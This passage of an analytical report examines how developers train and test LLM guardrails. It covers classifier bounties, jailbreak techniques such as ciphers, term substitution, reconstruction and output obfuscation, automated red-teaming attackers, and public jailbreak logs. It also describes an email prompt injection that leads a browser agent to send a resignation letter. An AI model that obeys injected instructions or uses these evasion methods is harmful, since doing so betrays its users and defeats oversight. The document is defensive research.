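For a project of 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from $0.95^{50}$, about 8%, to $0.77^{50}$, about two in a million. This calculation leaves out second attempts, but a real attacker could ask follow-up questions after a failure. The protection is also much weaker for shorter projects. With five steps, the chance falls only from 77% to 27%, so Willison's objection is stronger for harms that need little help.

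Sharma and colleagues then built a version practical enough for people to use. It covered only chemical weapons, and they tested it on generated jailbreaks, including 5,681 that used techniques not used to augment the training data. Claude refused over 95% of the held-out attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. They also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions, so chemists would have noticed them more than other users.

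This version did not train on data from automated red-teaming, although such data had helped the prototype. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues had found that the supposedly harmless examples from automated red-teaming were too similar to the forbidden categories, which made the labels noisy. The usable version's resistance to unfamiliar techniques therefore came from examples generated from the rules and rewritten in many ways. Adding more ways of rewriting the examples generally improved that resistance.

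The test attacks were new in form, but the rules already described the harm being requested, and the same team wrote both the training and the test attacks. The team also chose its thresholds partly by how many attacks they caught in its jailbreak dataset, which may have inflated the result.

Outsiders did better in a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, when Anthropic let anyone try to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post on the results, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on them. Nobody got Claude to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

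The winning strategies included ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. All were known techniques, and the training data had covered some of them. The demonstration's automatic grader made attacks easier by immediately showing participants whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and retrained the classifiers after the first successful attack.

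Anthropic then opened another bounty, on an updated version it had not yet deployed. In May 2025, it deployed Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4.

### Failures that more examples could not fix

During the first bounty, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the software around the output classifier. After the classifier flagged an answer, the system could still send the user up to 128 more tokens, enough for a short paragraph.

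They did not count this as a failure of the classifier, which had flagged the answer correctly. But the user still received the harmful text, and retraining would not have prevented that. Their automated test could not have found the error because it scored completed answers and never ran the code that was supposed to stop them. Bounty participants found it because they were attacking the whole system. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the successor, also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system from end to end.

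Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, for instance by scattering them through a long stretch of code, and has the guarded model reassemble them. The input classifier receives only the pieces. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer from the output classifier, for example by using the substituted terms described in the opening section.

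Anthropic had already tried to deal with disguised answers by training the first input classifier to block any request that set up a code, so that the output classifier would never have to interpret one. This worked only if the input classifier recognised every such request, and attackers got past it by hiding their instructions among harmless material.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. They found that reconstruction attacks often became visible once the model started to answer, because the reassembled pieces resembled ciphers that the classifier had already been trained to block. The earlier training data had been adequate for these attacks, but the classifier had been given the wrong text to read.

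Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, found when they tested several versions of the classifiers. Attackers could get past an early version by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched this. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful conversation. Anthropic restructured the guardrail in response, because a patch would have stopped only that jailbreak and not others like it.

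These testers had much more help than ordinary attackers. Anthropic gave them unguarded models to practise on, documents about the guardrail's design and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The scores let an attacker see whether a change to a failed attack brought it closer to success.

### What the vulnerability counts can show

Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack both designs, and Cunningham and colleagues compare the designs by counting serious vulnerabilities. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. By this measure, the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

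A Poisson model gives an idea of how far chance could explain the difference. Suppose each query has the same small probability $\lambda$ of revealing a serious vulnerability, independently of the others. The probability of finding $k$ in $n$ queries is then approximately

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda n}(\lambda n)^k}{k!}.$$

The exchange classifier's count of 2 gives an exact 95% interval of 0.24 to 7.22 for the expected number $\lambda n$. Dividing by its 226,000 queries gives a rate between 0.11 and 3.20 per 100,000 queries. The table shows the same calculation for all four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The last two are versions of the exchange classifier that use less compute.

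| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

The intervals for the first two designs overlap almost completely. If both designs had the same true rate, the 15 vulnerabilities would still split at least this favourably to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The data are compatible with the old design being anywhere from half as vulnerable as the new one to 19 times as vulnerable.

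Pooling the three designs that read the whole exchange gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is stronger evidence. If the true rates were equal, a result this favourable to them would occur only about 4.5% of the time. But Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns, and the designs guarded different models. The queries also aren't independent, because one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea. These intervals therefore understate the real uncertainty.

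The better argument for reading the whole exchange is that the classifier needs the context to interpret a disguised answer. The counts are consistent with this, but they are too small to show how much the change helped.

### Making the new design affordable

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a small classifier in front of it that reads all traffic and passes about 10% to the larger one, which makes the decision. Because a flag from the small classifier only sends traffic to the larger one, developers can set it to flag traffic readily without annoying users. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this cut the guardrail's compute use by a factor of 5.4.

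No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for this two-stage version. Experts working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it shows how much a bounty's result depends on who takes part. A red-teamer paid for a report may give up where a specialist with better tools would continue.

In the final system, the first check is a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either alone. Anthropic reports that the whole system requires roughly 1% extra computation when it guards Claude Opus 4.

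Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. None found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues also ran the system on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, with blocking turned off. It flagged 0.05% of requests.

Anthropic compares this with the earlier 0.38% and reports an 87% drop in refusals. That overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% came from a small sample and a different set of rules. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop was closer to a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage version both refused just under 0.04%, less than the final system.

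The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so the share of requests wrongly flagged may be lower. It doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed, because unflagged traffic is hard to audit.

By this stage people had probably contributed some training examples directly. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training, which suggests that other red-teamers' work had. They warn that developers who rely on synthetic tests alone can end up with a guardrail that does well only on those tests. One of their suggestions for future work is to use training data that looks more like production traffic, which the original method had left out.

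### Constitutional Classifiers in late 2026

Anthropic still uses written rules to train its guardrails. It launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, because it could not yet separate dangerous research from ordinary science with enough confidence. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic narrowed the block in August. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still sent to that model.

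A guardrail built this way can learn from deployment without training on users' conversations. If users report that it blocks questions about their blood tests, the developers can add a rule that permits such questions and generate thousands of examples from it. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms by adding permitted categories for requests that a previous version tended to block. As with OpenAI's written policies, someone must first notice the mistake, which is harder for missed attacks than for wrongly blocked requests.

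The security news site ThreatCluster reported that Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 after a jailbreak led to a 19-day suspension. Anthropic said at the time that the model's cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and that this margin was larger than for earlier models. It also opened a programme for outsiders to report cybersecurity jailbreaks. The September 2026 *System Card* for the next version, Fable 5.1, still lists additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

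FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, compared the defences of four companies' flagship models in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the forbidden requests in any one of five domains, which covered CBRN weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. The table includes the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

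| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok and Gemini, the expert's attacks succeeded far more often than the random ones but exposed largely the same weak points. This is encouraging for training on developer-written attacks, since a developer could have found those weaknesses with little effort by recombining public techniques. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best two systems to more than a year of work on layered defences. The test covered each system as a whole, so it can't show how much of Claude's resistance came from the classifiers and how much from the model's own training. FAR.AI had previously helped red-team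 Anthropic's classifiers.

A test that finds no successful jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks can't rule out a success rate of up to about 0.3%. The components can form more than 100 million combinations, so a 0.3% rate would mean more than 300,000 working jailbreaks. The automatic graders also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked.

The leaderboard ranks models by how hard they are to jailbreak, so blocking many harmless requests doesn't lower a model's rank. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, when Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology requests. The biology result therefore shares some of the weakness of the first bounty, in which the guardrail resisted attack but refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The biology result also doesn't show how well the narrower August classifier would have done.

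Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are expensive to run but can work where fixed attacks fail. Government testers used an automated attack of this kind on Anthropic's classifiers in 2025, refining a weaker jailbreak step by step until it was universal. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that expert testers had broken every system they tried, although the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

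## Automated attackers: generated misuse as training data for agent guardrails

The model that generated attacks for Anthropic's classifiers got no feedback on which ones worked. Other automated attackers repeatedly revise their attacks based on how the target responds, so they can find weaknesses that nobody described to them in advance. This is particularly useful for agents, because misusing an agent can take dozens of steps and people can't write thousands of such interactions by hand.

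### Building an attacker

The developer starts with a goal, such as getting an email agent to forward private documents to a stranger. A language model, called the attack model, proposes a way to achieve it. The target agent then runs in a test environment, which may be an isolated computer or another language model that simulates the replies from the agent's tools. A judge, usually also a language model, reviews what the agent did and decides whether the attack succeeded.

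The simplest attackers put the result back into the attack model's prompt and ask for a better attempt. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a method from 2023, works this way. With reinforcement learning, the developer also updates the attack model itself, so that it carries what it has learned from one goal to the next. If $G$ is the set of goals and $r(a,g)$ is the judge's score for attack $a$ on goal $g$, training adjusts the attack model $\pi$ to increase the average score:

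$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid g)}\left[r(a,g)\right].$$

The attack model can use any $a$ that raises this number. But the developer chose $G$, the judge and the environment that determines what the target can do. The attack model gets no reward for harm that isn't among the goals or that the judge doesn't detect.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

Nothing in $J$ rewards variety. If one attack works 90% of the time and another works 60% of the time, the attack model scores highest by always using the first, and a guardrail that learns from the results is trained on only that attack. Perez and colleagues saw this in 2022, when reinforcement learning made their attack model more successful but its questions less varied. Pushing for variety alone doesn't work either. OpenAI notes that automated red-teamers have tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new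 attacks that fail.

One remedy is to reward variety as well as success. Suppose the developer subtracts from each attack's reward half the share of earlier attacks that were of the same kind. If the attack model has used the first attack in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the first attack now earns $0.9 - 0.5p$ and the second earns $0.6 - 0.5(1-p)$. These are equal at $p = 0.8$, so an attack model that always picks the attack with the higher reward ends up using the weaker one one time in five.

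OpenAI's researchers developed a fuller version in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They applied it to jailbreaks and to prompt injections, which are hard to judge automatically because an injected instruction can ask for almost anything. A language model therefore wrote varied goals and a grading rule for each one. The attack model then made a series of attempts at each goal, and the researchers rewarded it for attacks that succeeded and differed from its earlier attempts.

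Someone still has to decide what counts as a different attack. If the measure compares wording, the attack model can earn the reward by paraphrasing, and the guardrail is trained on many versions of the same attack.

### A monitor for cyber misuse

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection AI published *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), an unusually detailed account of a guardrail trained partly on generated misuse. The guardrail, called the Iris Cyber Probe (ICP), reads the internal activations of the company's model Beam.

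To generate conversations, they first wrote objectives covering the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK and HackTricks, two public catalogues of hacking methods. For each technique, they distinguished harmless objectives from harmful ones. Writing a software patch is always harmless and stealing passwords is always harmful, but whether scanning a network is harmful depends on its purpose. They then described an environment for each objective, ranging from a programmer's computer to a power plant's server and the machines connected to it.

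The pipeline keeps the objective and environment separate from the other settings, so Alfano and colleagues could run the same objective with a different target model or user persona, a more or less aggressive attacker, or a longer conversation. The attack model had a catalogue of tactics. It could follow up on partial success, return to an earlier point and try another route, or change what the agent's tools reported. The saved conversation contains one route and leaves out the attempts the attack model abandoned.

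On 100 harmful objectives, this attacker got Beam to break the rules on half of them within 30 queries each, while PAIR needed 131. After 256 queries, it had succeeded on 84% and PAIR on 54%. Alfano and colleagues combined their attacker with PAIR and other methods to make the training data more varied.

A conversation with a harmful objective can contain harmless parts, since the agent may refuse or do some innocent work. Alfano and colleagues therefore had a language model divide each conversation into chunks of one request, action or explanation. A judge then answered a fixed set of questions about each chunk. When an answer was unclear, it moved to more specific questions or followed both branches. It labelled the chunk only if every branch led to the same verdict.

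ICP has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, which is tiny for a neural network. At each token it compresses Beam's activations into 64 numbers, updates a running memory of the conversation and produces a harm score. Training has to connect these token scores to labels that apply to whole chunks. If $s_t$ is the raw score at token $t$ of chunk $c$, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, the loss for the chunk is

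$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{t\in c}\alpha_t\,\ell(s_t,y_c), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\eta}}{\sum_{u\in c}e^{s_u/\eta}}.$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ favour the tokens with the highest scores. At ICP's setting of $\eta = 0.1$, a token that scores one unit below the highest-scoring token gets only about 1/22,000 of that token's weight. In practice, training on a harmful chunk pushes ICP to give at least one token a high score, while training on a harmless chunk pushes it to keep every token's score low.

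Labelling chunks made ICP better at locating harm. When Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe with one label per conversation, it was slightly better at telling which conversations contained harm but much worse at finding where the harm occurred. An operator needs the location to interrupt an agent at the right moment and to let it continue after a refusal.

### How the monitor did on other data

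ICP caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set when thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, and 65.0% when that limit was 1%.

More than half of the 52,387 training conversations came from deployment, although the abstract attributes the training data to automated red-teaming and outside vendors. About a third came from the generated campaign, and the rest from the vendors Gray Swan and Handshake. Alfano and colleagues do not explain how they collected the deployment conversations. At the 1% setting, ICP detected 92.1% of harmful conversations from the campaign but only 72.7% of those from deployment.

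To test how much the source of the training data mattered, they trained some probes on about 325,000 chunks from the campaign alone and others on about 316,000 from the campaign, deployment and vendors together. The two training sets were similar in size, a control that OpenAI's 2022 comparison lacked. The table gives a score that summarises recall at false positive rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first probe has ICP's design, the second scores each token separately, and the third takes a weighted average over the conversation.

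| Probe | Campaign test, campaign training | Campaign test, mixed training | Other test data, campaign training | Other test data, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running memory (ICP) | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.698 | 0.836 |
| Single token | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.774 |
| Weighted average | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.625 | 0.713 |

Mixed training raised ICP's score on deployment and vendor data by 0.138 and lowered its score on campaign data by only 0.007. The deployment and vendor data is also harder in itself, since ICP still scored lower on it than on campaign data after mixed training. The comparison doesn't show how much the deployment data alone helped, because Alfano and colleagues added the vendors' examples at the same time and pooled them with deployment data in the test.

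Changes within the campaign made much less difference. ICP-style probes trained in simulated environments did almost as well on conversations in which the agent's tools really ran. Switching between direct and adversarial requests also changed the score very little. The largest drop, 0.029, came from training on conversations produced by a different model. So even wide variation in the pipeline's settings did not reproduce whatever made the deployment and vendor conversations different. A developer who tested only within the campaign would have concluded that the guardrail generalised well.

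Alfano and colleagues also tested ICP on 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users. At the 5% setting, it flagged 0.56% of them, which suggests that false alarms would be much rarer in ordinary coding work than in the difficult validation set.

They then replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Shade had succeeded against Beam in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, and ICP flagged all but 87 of those successes, which would cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But Shade had attacked Beam without ICP in place, so it had no chance to adapt. For 16 of the 88 forbidden behaviours, at least one recorded attack still got through, so an adaptive attacker would have had successful attacks to build on. Gray Swan had also supplied some of the training data, which makes this test less independent than the coding sessions.

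### The judge's blind spots

The same judge labelled the training set and the main test set, so ICP's 93.1% recall measures agreement with that judge. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model prompted to score each chunk in a single call, had 72.7% recall. Part of ICP's lead may come from having learned how this judge applies the rules, since Kimi K3 was not trained on the judge's labels.

Alfano and colleagues found signs that ICP sometimes outperformed its teacher. ICP flagged 21% of the supposedly harmless chunks in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of chunks in conversations with no harm. When they read the flagged chunks from the harmful conversations, many appeared to be harmful.

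A probe trained on a judge's labels can correct the judge's scattered mistakes. If the judge labels most thefts of customer data correctly but misses a few, the probe still learns what such thefts look like. But if the judge always labels one kind of theft as routine maintenance, the probe learns to do the same, and the test counts that as correct. Generating more conversations would only add more of these wrong labels.

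The judge's mistakes also affect the search. If the judge misses the harm an attack causes, the attack counts as a failure and the attack model drops it. False positives can be just as damaging in reinforcement learning, because the attack model may learn to produce harmless conversations that the judge marks as harmful.

Training and testing both excluded the cases that the judge couldn't decide. These made up 0.47% of requests in the deployment data and 0.05% in the campaign, so real users seem to have written ambiguous requests about nine times as often as the attacker did.

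### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

OpenAI uses an automated attacker mainly to improve the guarded model itself. The agent in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, can read web pages and email and act on the user's behalf, so an attacker can hide instructions in almost anything the agent reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company trained a language model to find such attacks.

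While planning an attack, OpenAI's attack model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attack model revises the draft and tries again, often several times, before submitting a final version. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for successful attacks. The model has an advantage over outside attackers because they can't see the agent's full reasoning. It learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps.

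OpenAI writes that the attacker also used "novel attack strategies" that did not appear in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it because the company doesn't say how many strategies there were, how it compared them with earlier attacks or which outside reports it checked. OpenAI demonstrates one attack, an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the chief executive a resignation letter instead. The outcome is unusual, but hiding instructions in an email was already a familiar technique, and OpenAI does not identify this attack as one of the novel strategies.

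After its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, OpenAI trained the browser agent to ignore them, concentrating on attacks that still worked, and gave the updated model to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context and other safeguards around the model. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can use that technique in the same process.

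By July 2026, OpenAI had trained an attack model called GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time (The Hacker News, 2026). An attacker trained against one fixed defender can end up with attacks that work mainly on that defender. In self-play, the defenders change as they learn, so the attacker has to keep looking for new attacks.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. GPT-5.5 was only four months older, but the two models may differ in other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. GPT-Red could have achieved this higher success rate by using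 well-known techniques better, without finding new ones.

### How much of what they find is new

Anthropic has published a more direct measure of novelty. In November 2026 it described Anvil, an automated attacker based on Claude that runs many attempts in parallel and revises each according to the target's replies. Researchers can give it starting strategies. Anthropic compared samples of Anvil's attacks on its biology classifiers with samples from human red-teamers, and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies. Humans and Anvil had both found 30 of these, humans alone had found 18, and Anvil alone had found 6, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

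By this count, Anvil and people shared 30 strategies, while six were found only by Anvil and 18 only by people. Anvil's six were more effective, with a median score of 0.65 compared with 0.38 for the 18 found only by people. Anvil also did better on average in 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The exact counts depend on how finely Claude divided the strategies, and an attack missing from a sample may still have occurred elsewhere.

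Anvil was a much stronger attacker overall. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares it with the best attacks submitted to the company's bug bounties, using eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers. Anvil matched or beat the best bounty attack in all 24 combinations, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anvil is clearly better for finding out before launch how badly a guardrail can fail on these questions, but a developer who wants training data covering as many strategies as possible still has reason to pay human attackers.

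In all these comparisons, "novel" means a new route to a harm the developers had already listed. Anvil looked for answers to eight questions Anthropic had written. Reflection AI's attacker pursued techniques from catalogues of known hacking methods, including ATT&CK, which MITRE compiles from attacks that real intruders have carried out. So even this generated data depends indirectly on observed failures.

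An automated attacker might by chance generate the opening section's request to forward a confidential file, but a judge without information about the confidentiality agreement would record the request as normal work. A language model can add more goals to the attacker's list, but it has no information about the agreement either.

For the listed harms, generated attacks can help guardrails stop real attackers. Anthropic used Anvil to improve classifiers that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. In a replay of fixed attacks, the classifiers' miss rate fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. In live traffic, the success rate of extraction attempts fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Claude Fable 5.1. 智东西 notes that Anthropic made other improvements over the same period and doesn't credit Anvil with the whole decline.

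When Anvil could adapt to the new classifiers, it still got past them, but it needed about three times as many requests. A miss rate of 0.4% on recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifiers would stop an attacker who keeps trying.

### Are real attacks too rare to learn from?

Developers who rely on automated attackers often argue that they have no alternative. In a talk for SecWest, a security conference organiser, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju argued that a new guardrail has almost no labelled attacks to learn from, and that once it is in use, real attacks arrive too rarely and unpredictably to keep it up to date. Bolloju's team therefore runs agents that continuously attack the live guardrail. The team retrains the guardrail on confirmed misses and on legitimate requests that it wrongly blocked, and releases the new version only if recall holds up and false positives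 stay within a set limit.

The first half of the argument is hard to dispute, but the second half depends on the size of the service. The hypothetical service in the opening section received 200 harmful requests per million, which adds up to 73,000 a year at a million requests a day. A company with 10,000 requests a day would get about 730 a year at the same rate, spread over many kinds of harm. Rarity is a serious problem for the small company, while the large one has plenty of examples and mainly needs a way to find them.

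Attacks can also seem rare because nobody has noticed them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that prompts Claude, after each response, to assess whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request. Since June 2026, the system has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't include misuse that both the check and the classifier missed.

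Reflection AI's data also suggests that developers can find large numbers of real examples. Of the 3,277 deployment conversations in its test set, 1,459 contained at least one harmful chunk. Ordinary traffic can't contain that high a proportion, so the company presumably selected the conversations, but it had evidently found enough harmful examples to train on.

The argument is much stronger for biological weapons, for the reasons that led Anthropic to generate its examples from written rules. For common kinds of misuse, a guardrail trained only on generated attacks may keep passing Bolloju's release rule after real users have moved on to misuse that the generator never produces. This can happen if the developers measure recall on attacks from the same generator. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic has already used what self-assessment found in live conversations to improve its other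 classifiers.

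## Attacks collected from the public: chat logs and jailbreak contests

A developer with little traffic can still train a guardrail on attacks by real people. Some researchers have run free chatbots and published what users typed, and some companies hold contests that pay strangers to break a model. These people might try attacks that the developer's own team wouldn't think of, but they aren't the developer's users, and what they try depends on their reasons for taking part.

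### Who uses a free chatbot

Much of this research draws on two public logs of about a million conversations each. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave the public free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account needed, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. The log covers about 205,000 IP addresses from April 2023 to May 2024. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains five months of conversations from a free website where visitors could try 25 models or compare two side by side.

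Free, anonymous services seem to attract a lot of misuse. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share. About 89% of the flagged messages in WildChat were sexual, which helps explain how Anthropic could use the dataset as a sample of harmless traffic for a guardrail against weapons.

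Many of WildChat's jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts that circulate online. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of the seven most common ones, and 211 users sent the most popular one a total of 3,903 times. The log is therefore better evidence of which attacks are common than of how many different ones exist.

The choice of models also affects what a log contains. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the classifier flagged user messages in about 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, an open model with little safety training, but in under 3% of those with the much more cautious Llama-2-13B-chat. People who wanted forbidden answers may have chosen models that would give them, or a few heavy users may account for the difference. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted.

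Even the two chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, differ. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring them, finds a cluster of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models, and finds many adversarial and explicit prompts early in these conversations.

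A later release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but its newest data may be less useful. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses towards the end, so it analysed only the conversations before September 2024 to avoid most of the traffic that wasn't really conversation.

### From social media to chat

Before such logs existed, developers mostly trained toxicity classifiers on social media posts and comments. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well those classifiers worked on messages to chatbots. Its labelled set contains 10,166 messages sampled from two weeks of traffic to a public demo of the Vicuna chatbot. Four researchers labelled over half of them by hand, and an existing classifier marked the rest as clearly harmless. About 7% of all the messages were toxic, including the 1.75% that were jailbreaks.

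At their recommended settings, OpenAI's classifier caught 11.7% of the toxic messages and Google's Perspective caught 2.7%. Lin and colleagues then trained the same small language model, RoBERTa, on different datasets and tested each version on half of ToxicChat. The table shows some of the results in percent.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
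| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen (machine-written statements about social groups) | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with older chatbots) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
| Six earlier datasets combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat (the other half) | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Training on about 5,000 real chat messages from ToxicChat improved the classifier more than training on earlier datasets up to ten times larger. The best of the earlier datasets also consisted of conversations with chatbots, so the form of the text seems to matter a lot. Chatbot users ask questions or give instructions, which can look harmless, whereas people posting on social media state opinions. The classifier trained on ToxiGen caught nearly as many jailbreaks as the one trained on ToxicChat, but about four in five of the messages it flagged were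 harmless.

The 83.5% is probably too optimistic. The test half contained fewer than 100 jailbreaks, written in the same two weeks as those in the training half. Lin and colleagues split the data at random, and users copy jailbreaks from one another, so some test jailbreaks may have had near-copies in the training half.

Zheng and colleagues got a similar improvement from their own log. They fine-tuned the small model Vicuna-7B on about 1,000 flagged messages from each of five categories and 1,000 normal ones, with explanations written by GPT-4. On 110 difficult messages, the fine-tuned model's F1 score was 0.65, up from 0.35 before fine-tuning and close to GPT-4's 0.71. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.36, but this comparison is unfair because Zheng and colleagues built the test from messages that an earlier version of that classifier had missed.

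### Recombining users' tactics

Chat logs contain many copies of a few attacks, and most of them are about sex. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, describes a way to create more varied attacks from these logs. The method separates the tactic in each jailbreak (such as a fictional setting or a reassuring disclaimer) from the request it disguises, then applies the tactics to other requests.

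The researchers began with conversations from both logs that OpenAI's classifier had flagged. They sent each prompt to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that produced an answer Llama Guard classified as harmful. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts, then used GPT-4 to look for the same tactics and new ones in the rest. This yielded about 105,000 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics.

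WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 examples, started with plain harmful requests that GPT-4 wrote in 13 risk categories. A language model then rewrote each request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and filters removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or become harmless. Over 78,000 of the examples are harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

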